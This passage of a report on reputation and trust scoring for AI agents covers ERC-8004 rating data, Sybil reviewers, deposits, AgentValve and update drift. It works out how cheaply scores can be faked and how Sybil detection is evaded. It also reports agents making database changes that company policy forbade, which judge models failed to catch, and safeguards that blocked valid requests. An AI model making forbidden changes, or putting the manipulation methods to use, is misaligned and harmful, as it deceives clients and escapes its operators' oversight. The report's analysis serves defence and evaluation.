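| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
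| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once those records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The researchers argue that clients can rely on a score only if the ratings use the same scale, a few dishonest raters can't move it at will, each rating reflects a real interaction, and manipulation costs more than it earns. They conclude that the registry's plain average meets none of these conditions.

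The standard deliberately lets raters record any number, including response times and revenue, so an agent with a quality rating of 80 and a revenue entry of 1,600 has an average of 840. Looking at one tag at a time doesn't fully solve this, because raters can use different scales under the same tag. The "review" tag on Ethereum mixes scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, so a 4 could mean excellent or terrible.

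A record counted as having evidence if its linked file named a payment or a task. The researchers also checked whether Base's reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer used by x402, a protocol for payments between programs. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The rest could still be genuine, because a client may have used a free service or paid in another way. But 11,800 of the rated agents on Base, about 41%, had no registration file at the end of the study, so a client who found one in the registry would have had no published way to contact it.

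The scores are also inconsistent across chains. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the rank correlation between their average ratings on the two chains was 0.05. Raters on the two chains score different qualities, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a client can hardly treat either average as a general measure of the agent.

### What it costs to move a score

The registry puts almost no limit on the numbers, so one record can set its plain average to any value. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker submits the value

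(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

A service that ignores values outside 0 to 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still add perfect scores. The number needed to raise the average to τ, rounded up, is

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two perfect scores to reach 90. An agent with 200 ratings at the same average needs 100 perfect scores, which would cost 27 cents on Base. Most agents in the registry have very few ratings, so a single perfect score was enough to lift the typical agent below 90 to that mark. The costs in the table are therefore the transaction fee for one rating, excluding the small cost of opening and funding a new wallet.

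The study compares this cost with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. Past income isn't what an attacker would gain, though, and earnings this small would attract few fraudsters. The greater concern is that the fee for a rating doesn't rise with the amount at stake, so it would cost no more to promote an agent that handles $10,000 contracts.

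Shrinkage doesn't help much when fake ratings are this cheap. A hundred perfect ratings written at once would give an unused agent a score of 0.976 under Cairn's formula, if Cairn accepted them.

### How the study identified Sybil reviewers

A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay for its first transaction, and the blockchain records who sent it. The researchers traced each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's own first funder if there was one. They flagged reviewers whose money traced back to the same wallet and grouped them together, even across blockchains.

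Grouping accounts only by who first funded them can flag honest people. Many users get their first coins by withdrawing them from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one wallet. The rule would put all those customers in one group. A platform that pays its new users' first transaction fees would have the same effect.

Some of the groups did behave like one operator. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and gave the same score in 73.2% of them. They wrote 6,295 records in their busiest 24 hours, so they must have used a program.

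But the score they repeated was 70, which is an odd rating to give if they were promoting their own agents. To measure how flagged records affected scores, the researchers removed them from agents that also had other feedback. The typical score fell by 11.0 points on Ethereum but rose by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base, so flagged reviewers had generally raised scores only on Ethereum. The drop there was 15.9 points for agents with a valid registration file and a listed service, which are the ones a client might hire. Some groups on the other two chains may belong to monitoring services that automatically rate every agent they find, so their ratings aren't necessarily fraudulent, though they aren't independent opinions either.

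The rule can also miss real Sybil identities. It ignores funding from smart contracts, which are often a routine part of how a blockchain works. On Base, the researchers found one operator using a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. This is probably the clearest case of manufactured praise in the study, but the rule behind the headline percentages would miss it. A careful attacker could also evade the rule by funding each wallet from a different source.

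Payment evidence raises a further doubt about the flags. On Base, the rule flagged 92.6% of the records that claimed proof of payment and the same share of those with no payment evidence. If the proofs identified real clients and the flags identified fake ones, the share should be much lower among records with proof, so at least one of these signals is weaker than it looks. The researchers blame the proofs, because nobody verifies them and a rater can enter anything. Yet 669 of the 770 proofs on Base contain a code that leads to an actual transfer. The raters may have paid themselves or copied other people's payments, or the rule may have flagged real customers.

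*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* says in its summary that the flagged reviewers show coordinated Sybil behaviour, whereas *AgentValve* calls the groups "candidate" campaigns. *AgentValve*'s more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since nobody has checked the flags against a set of known fakes. The percentages show how many reviewers deserve suspicion. The finding that about 99% of the records lack evidence is firmer, because it doesn't depend on the flags.

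### Whether the registry should filter ratings

ERC-8004's designers expected people to combine many ratings and filter or weight them by the rater's reputation, rather than rely on a single rating or the plain average. They explained on Ethereum's discussion forum that this is hard to do on a blockchain. The registry therefore publishes the ratings in a common format, so that competing services can compute scores from them. The deployed contract also requires a client to list the raters it wants to include in an average.

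According to the study, this plan depends on a reputation system for raters that doesn't exist yet. Filtering by tag can't make ratings comparable while people use different scales under the same tag. A scoring service outside the blockchain still has to work with the same records, which are easy to create and have no supporting evidence.

The designers can fairly respond that the one-record attack works only on an average they warned people not to use. Some services already avoid that average. Quicknode, for example, counts only values from 0 to 100 under approved tags and gives less weight to wallets with little history. But the study is right about missing evidence, because no later filter can establish that a job took place if the record doesn't identify it.

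The researchers' proposals would still allow competing scores. They suggest a public list of tags with fixed units and ranges, and a default score that uses a median or trimmed mean and limits each reviewer's contribution. They would also require every rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task. If that requirement is too strict at first, the registry could report how many of an agent's ratings have such evidence and how many don't. Reporting these counts seems worthwhile whatever else changes, because it excludes nobody and shows clients how little of the feedback can be verified.

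### When dishonest raters become the majority

The study of ERC-8004 can't show how well a score resists attack, because nobody knows which of the agents are good. Chard and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating agents whose behaviour they set. They ran each experiment 100 times with Cairn's scoring formula.

Slanderers gave every other agent a zero. While they were a minority, the system almost never misclassified an honest agent as bad. As their share approached half, errors rose steeply until the system misclassified nearly all the honest agents. Colluders did good work only for their own group, giving its members perfect scores and everyone else zero. They were also easy to detect until they became the majority.

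The failure is sudden because all honest agents approach the cutoff together. Suppose a share d of raters are slanderers who give every honest agent 0, and the rest give 1. Every honest agent then has an expected average of 1 − d. With 100 ratings each and a cutoff of 0.5, the system would wrongly distrust about 2% of honest agents if 40% of raters were slanderers, and about 97% if 60% were.

An honest majority of raters gives little protection if anyone can create more raters. The average rated agent on Ethereum has two ratings, so three false ones would outnumber them, at a cost of about 17 cents. The simulation didn't test this because its agents couldn't open new accounts, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. Cairn's keys for raters help only if one person can't easily get many of them.

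Camouflage was less of a problem in the simulation. The system detected 95% of the agents that turned bad, and it detected the rest when the simulation ran longer. But it could detect them only because later clients honestly reported the failures after receiving bad work.

### Bad agents that nobody tests

Detection also depended heavily on how clients chose agents. Chard and colleagues measured it with an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of accusations that are correct, with recall, the share of bad agents that the system catches:

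F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 1.00 when clients chose agents at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to agents' scores. It fell to 0.07 when they hired only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. If every accusation in that last case was correct, the system caught only about 4% of the bad agents.

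Agents below the strict filter's cutoff get no more work, so they receive no more ratings. A single rating of zero is enough to put a new agent below the cutoff.

The filter may protect clients quite well despite an F1 of 0.07, since an agent without work can't do much damage. But it harms honest agents. If a competitor's false zero puts a newcomer below the cutoff, the newcomer gets no chance to correct the record. Even without a false rating, a newcomer would need two recent ratings to reach the required confidence, and it can't get them if all clients use the filter. Choosing agents in proportion to their scores detected almost as many bad agents and still gave low-rated ones some work.

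### What the defences cost honest newcomers

Most defences require something that fake accounts lack, such as a payment, a deposit or a long history, but honest newcomers often lack these too.

**Proof of payment.** Requiring a payment works better against slander than against self-praise, because an attacker would have to buy something from a competitor to slander it, while an operator praising its own agent can pay itself and lose only the fees. If a platform keeps 5% of each payment, a false review backed by a $100 purchase costs $5. That is far more than 0.27 cents, so the requirement would still stop the cheapest campaigns.

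The system must verify the payment, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends checking that the money reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the rating appeared. But almost all the traceable payment codes on Base led to a shared escrow account, which holds the client's money until the work is done and then pays the agent at a different address. The study found no overlap between those addresses and the agents' registered wallets. An honest agent paid through escrow would therefore fail the check until the escrow and rating systems shared a job number. New agents would also get no credit for free trials. The study also suggests that a marketplace could accept proof of a completed task instead.

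**Deposits.** A participant in Ethereum's forum proposed that every agent put down a deposit, with larger deposits for more valuable work. If a client complained and independent judges agreed, the agent would lose part of its deposit, and some of that money would go to the client. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* suggests a similar deposit for raters, which they would lose if a dispute showed a rating to be false.

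A deposit deters cheats only if someone catches them. Let D be the deposit, i the interest lost while it is locked up, p the chance that an honest party loses it by mistake, and q the chance that a cheat loses it. The expected costs are

honest party: D(i + p)

cheat: D(i + q)

Suppose i is 5%, p is 2% and q is 10%. To deter a fraud worth $500, the deposit must be more than $3,333. A deposit of that size would cost an honest agent about $233. Better detection would allow a smaller deposit. The deposit would burden a newcomer with no income more than an established firm, and a well-funded fraudster could also afford it. Requiring deposits from raters would also discourage ordinary clients from leaving feedback, which they already have little reason to do.

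Limiting how much each rater can move a score does newcomers very little harm. On Base, one wallet had rated the same agent 1,181 times, and a cap per wallet would remove nearly all the effect of those ratings. The cap would not hurt an honest agent with three separate clients, but it would reduce the weight of repeat ratings from an agent's only client. An attacker can get around the cap by opening more wallets, so the study proposes a second cap on each group of wallets with a common funder. That would also reduce the weight of real clients who funded their wallets from the same exchange.

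Another defence limits the score of any agent with few ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed scoring layer for ERC-8004, halves the score of an agent with one rating and gives full credit only at 1,024. An honest specialist that does two jobs a week would need almost ten years to reach 1,024 ratings, even if every client rated it, but an attacker on Base could buy that many for about $2.76 in fees. Unless the system first verifies that the ratings are real, the rule mainly penalises the honest agent.

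**Rater standing.** Quicknode's lower weight for ratings from wallets with little history makes a flood of new accounts less effective. But it also discounts a real client's first review, and a new agent may depend on new clients. An attacker can prepare by opening wallets months in advance and making a few small transactions with each. Methods such as EigenTrust are harder to fool, but they require a newcomer to be introduced by someone with standing. In *AgentValve*, a new provider can pay a trusted participant a fee for its first connection.

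Scoring agents on their rating history can also create a new way to attack them. Quicknode lowers an agent's reliability score when clients frequently revoke their ratings of it, which might expose an agent that pressures clients to withdraw complaints. But a competitor could lower the agent's score by repeatedly posting ratings and revoking them. A safer rule would count revocations against the wallet that made them.

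Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person is the most direct defence against Sybil attacks, but it excludes people who can't or won't complete the check. It can also expose who does business with whom, because ERC-8004's records are public and permanent. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes credentials that would let a participant prove a claim, such as being a real person, without adding to that public record.

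Even perfect proof of personhood would leave collusion possible, because real people can agree to praise one another or rent out their credentials. It also doesn't fit peer ratings, where the raters are programs and one company may legitimately run thousands. A marketplace could verify the company instead and limit the combined influence of all its agents. Each company would then need only one check and couldn't gain votes by starting more copies.

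## How to use a record when choosing an agent

After setting aside ratings that look fake, a client can compare an agent's completion rate, user ratings and peer ratings. If all three are high and based on plenty of evidence, they support one another, because each covers things the others miss. If they differ, the pattern usually narrows down what is wrong, and one more check can often identify the problem.

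The client should first find out whose jobs the figures come from. In PersonaCUABench, which gave the same tasks to different simulated users, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second of nine models on requests in their original wording and seventh on requests from older adults. Li and colleagues found that a model's completion score differed by 0.10 to 0.13 between its best and worst groups of users. The gap between the best and worst models was not much larger, at 0.14 for experts and 0.16 for older adults. A company that serves pensioners may therefore learn more from fifty jobs an agent did for older customers than from five hundred it did for engineers.

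### When the figures disagree

A high completion rate with low user ratings suggests a fault that the checker misses. The agent may explain its work badly, do things nobody asked for, or produce wrong work that a weak checker accepts. Users' comments and job transcripts will usually show which.

An agent may have a low completion rate but high user ratings for two reasons. Users may be satisfied only because they can't see the failure, like the customer whose T-shirt order stayed unchanged. Or the checker may be marking good work as failed, for instance when an agent stops at a draft because the user asked for one. To tell which is happening, the client can take some failed jobs with good ratings and compare what each user requested with the final state of the system. If a requested change is missing, the completion rate is right and the ratings are misleading. If the agent stopped because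 the user asked it to, the checker needs correcting.

When peers rate an agent well and users rate it badly, the agent may be a dependable supplier that is poor at dealing with people. Or another agent may have given it an incomplete brief, as in the case of the hotel without a lift. The messages between the two agents show what each asked for.

High user ratings combined with low peer ratings often point to faults that users never see, such as slow replies and duplicate orders. The client's own software can measure these on a few dozen calls. If the measurements look fine, the client should check how many companies the low peer ratings come from, because one competitor may have written them all.

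### An agent with 96%, 0.62 and 0.91

Suppose an agent reconciles invoices for small firms. It has passed 480 of 500 jobs (96%), according to a checker that tests whether the totals in the accounts match the bank statement. Of the 50 users who rated it, 31 gave a thumbs up, for a score of 0.62. Other agents, mostly currency converters and banking services, rate it 0.91.

The three figures average 0.83. An agent with 0.83 on every measure would have the same average, but the client would have no particular reason to worry about how it treats users.

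Some explanations for the 0.62 have nothing to do with the agent's work. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, which the client can check by comparing the agent with others that do the same work on the same site. The client should also make sure that 0.62 is a plain average, because a formula like the one Chard and colleagues use pulls even a perfect record towards 0.5 when there are few ratings.

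If comparable agents get 0.85, the client can read the comments and transcripts for all 19 negative ratings. It should also have an accountant recheck 30 passed jobs chosen at random, since most users never left a rating.

| Cause | Comments | Transcripts and accounts | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | Users can't tell what changed | The accounts are right, but the summary is hard to follow | Hire the agent if a bookkeeper will read its work |
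| Exceeding the request | Supplier names or old entries have changed | The totals are right, but the agent edited other records | Give it a copy of the accounts and approve each change |
| Faulty checker | Customers get reminders for bills they have paid | The totals match, but payments are set against the wrong invoices | Ignore the 96% and use a stricter check |

The peer rating can't distinguish these causes. A currency converter receives the same tidy requests in all three cases.

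Suppose the accountant finds mistakes in 6 of the 30 passed jobs. That suggests about 20% of the passes are wrong, and that the true completion rate is closer to 77% than to the published 96%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 87%, but even 87% is well below the published figure.

The causes can also occur together, and the most common one may not be the most serious. If 14 of the 19 users complain about confusing summaries and two report that the agent deleted old invoices, the deletions should matter more to the client.

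### AgentReputation's rules for choosing

Reading transcripts takes too long for a marketplace to do it for every hire. AgentReputation, which Chishti and colleagues proposed in May 2026, would replace much of this work with rules. In their example of the $10 million smart contract, the rules favour an agent with 30 expert-checked security audits over one with 500 debugging jobs.

An agent has a separate "reputation card" for its history in each type of work. For a security audit, the system uses only the security card, which gives more weight to recent jobs and stricter checks. Before the work starts, the task owner must state what the check will cover, how it will work and what counts as success.

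A "policy engine" then applies rules to the card to rank the candidates, set which data and tools the chosen agent may use, and set how strictly to check its work. Only automated scanners had checked the debugging specialist's 10 audits, so the engine could reject it for the large contract or require a bigger deposit. The specialist could still build up its card by taking smaller security jobs under expert review. If anyone later proves misconduct, the agent loses its deposit, its score falls and its next jobs get stricter checks.

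AgentReputation is only a proposed framework. Chishti and colleagues report no experiment or deployment, so there is no evidence yet that its rules pick better agents than a simple success rate would. They also acknowledge that the framework ranks expert review above automated tests without setting the relative weights a scoring formula would need, such as whether one expert review should count as much as two test runs or twenty.

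Even the best candidate may not be good enough. A success rate of 85% over 30 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 94%. An owner with $10 million at stake might reasonably hire a second auditor.

It also helps to know the usual score for the type of task. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market in which each agent has a separate reputation for each type of task, and it computes a base rate for each task from recent scores. A client who knew the base rate could see that a score of 85% is poor for currency conversion but perhaps excellent for finding security flaws.

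### Newcomers

A new agent has no record, and it can't build one if clients hire only agents with established scores. In Cairn's simulation, such a strict filter also left most bad agents undetected. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could put down larger deposits, do demonstration tasks or start in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems. They leave the right balance for future research.

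Johnson's system for shared knowledge bases puts new agents on probation. Their work goes into a separate queue for extra scrutiny, and their votes have the minimum weight. They can't review other agents' work until they have completed a set number of interactions and reached a minimum score.

A client can run its own trial with small, recent jobs whose correct answers it already knows. These are better than published tests, which an operator may have tuned its agent to pass. But a short trial is weak evidence. An agent that succeeds only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 10 jobs in a row. To rule out a success rate below 90% at the same 5% threshold, the client would need 29 passes in a row. At $20 a job, that trial would cost $580, and the client would lose little more than that if the agent had no access to anything valuable.

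Small jobs are a better test of skill than of honesty, because an operator who plans to steal has little to gain from a $20 job. The client should therefore raise the limit in steps, and might ask for a deposit before the first large job. Deposits cost honest agents money, and Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits can also change how much effort an honest agent puts in. A modest deposit with a cap on job size may work better than a large deposit alone.

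### Agents whose model has changed

When an agent's model changes, its earlier record only partly applies. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as the provider releases a new version of its model, discarding the old monitoring baseline, and reinstating the agent only after it passes a new validation. This is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but for a writing assistant that gets weekly updates, the interruptions would probably be worse than the occasional bad draft.

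A cheaper option is to give the old and new versions the same fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes, for example from refusing a refund to authorising it:

D = share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g(x) is what the agent does with request x, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or taking an action. A change in g(x) isn't always a fault, but the client can use it to choose which cases to inspect. The measure doesn't detect when the agent still answers a request but the answer has become wrong, so the client also needs to score answers for correctness.

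Some differences are noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. A client should therefore run the old version twice on the same requests to see how much it varies. If its answers differ on 5% of requests, a D of 6% means little, but a D of 30% means that much of the old record may no longer apply.

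The client may not hear about an update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a strong effect with GPT-4o in May 2026 and none in June, with the same procedure and the same dated model name. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation, but this is a single case with eight runs each month. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that, in a small manual test, a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. Ordinary randomness could explain that failure, but repeating the fixed requests every month or so would catch larger unannounced changes.

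The client then has to decide how much of the old record to keep. In the example of the agent with 460 successes in 500 jobs, an update cuts the true success rate to 60%. If the agent then succeeds in 30 of its next 50 jobs, the full record gives a beta score of 0.89. The score is 0.75 if the client counts each old job as a tenth of a job, and 0.60 if it discards the old jobs. The one-tenth weight is only a judgement, and a client could keep most of the record when D is close to the noise and very little when D is large.

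Evidence that an owner refused refunds or hid failures should stay on the agent's record after any update, because a new model doesn't change what the owner did. Clearing the record would also encourage owners to release an update after every bad month. Good conduct with sensitive permissions, however, depended partly on the old model, so the client should test the updated agent before restoring access to payments or private data.

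### AgentValve and the money at risk

A client can also limit its losses in case the record is wrong. *AgentValve* does this for payments between agents on a blockchain. It replaces a public score with a network of links, each showing how much money one participant is willing to risk on another.

Suppose a client's agent has a $50 link to a broker, and the broker has a $30 link to a translator. The client can pay the translator up to $30 through this chain, even though they have never dealt with each other. If it pays $20, the system sends the money immediately and reserves $20 on both links, so no other payment can use the same allowance.

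If the client is satisfied, the reserve is released and the client gains a direct $20 link to the translator. If the client leaves negative feedback, the two links permanently shrink to $30 and $10, so the broker also loses some standing for having vouched for the translator. Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, restores both links without adding a new one.

Fake accounts can't increase the limit. If honest participants have only two links to a fraudster's group, each worth $10, at most $20 of their money is at risk at any moment. The fraudster can open thousands of accounts and have them praise one another, but every payment from an honest participant must still cross one of those two links. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee for its first link, equal to the link's value.

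In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts under two policies based on total feedback, but stayed the same with AgentValve. The result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software enforces the rule. The fee for a common payment was about $0.04 to $0.21, which is small for a $20 job but too much for a call that costs a fraction of a cent.

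The main drawback is that the system refuses many honest payments while the network is sparse. The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026 and tried 100 payments of up to about $12. Fifty went through when each payment could use up to eight paths of up to ten links each. Another 44 were impossible because the network lacked capacity, and the limits on paths and links blocked the other six. On an artificial network with 8,192 participants and many more links, 99% of payments went through with only two paths.

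AgentValve still depends on feedback. Its $20 limit applies to losses at any one time, not to the total over time. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system restores the links and the fraudster can take another $20. With a one-week deadline, losses could reach $1,040 a year. A hostile buyer can also tie up honest participants' links by leaving payments unresolved until the deadline.

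The limit covers only the payment itself. An agent that earns $5 for tidying a database can still delete the database.

### Failures too rare for a record

A client that gives an agent access to a valuable database needs to know how often it causes serious damage, and a good record says surprisingly little about that. Suppose an agent has done 300 jobs without a serious failure. If the chance of one is p on each job and the jobs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The highest p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time satisfies

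(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.01. For n jobs the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The agent could therefore still cause serious damage in up to about 1% of jobs. A client that gave it 1,000 jobs a year could expect as many as ten such failures. The client would need about 30,000 clean jobs to bring the limit down to one in 10,000, and most agents would probably have switched to a new model long before then.

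The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If people notice only one in five serious failures, 300 jobs with no reported failures are still consistent with a serious failure rate of up to about 5%. If the record consists of user ratings, n is the number of jobs that users rated. If users rate 2% of jobs, 300 jobs produce about six ratings, and six good ratings rule out very little.

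Severe failures can also look like good service. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested airline and retail agents in 2,160 conversations and recorded every change the agents made to the database. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a change that company policy prohibited. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel it, and the conversation ended politely.

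A judge model passed 10 or 11 of those 11 conversations, even when it had the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the correct conversations.

A simple rule did much better. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one, and it caught all 11 cases without using a model. The benchmark's answer key identified the tasks that called for a change, but a real company would first have to work that out itself. The rule would also miss an agent that changed the wrong reservation when a change was due.

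Without safeguards, prohibited changes occurred in 19.3% of conversations in the airline tests and 0.8% in the retail tests. An agent with the retail rate would have about a 9% chance of getting through 300 jobs without making one, so some agents with clean records would be no safer than the rest.

When one failure could be ruinous, the client should decide based on what the agent's permissions let it do. The client can give the agent a copy of the database, keep backups out of its reach, and require a person to approve payments and deletions. With these precautions, the client can still use the record to choose between agents, because the worst outcome no longer depends on which one it picks.

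The precautions need testing too. Im tried three automatic safeguards, including one that checked the evidence before each database change, and none significantly reduced the number of prohibited changes. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary they read left out details such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Before relying on such a safeguard, a client can test it with a few dozen requests it should block and a few dozen it should allow.
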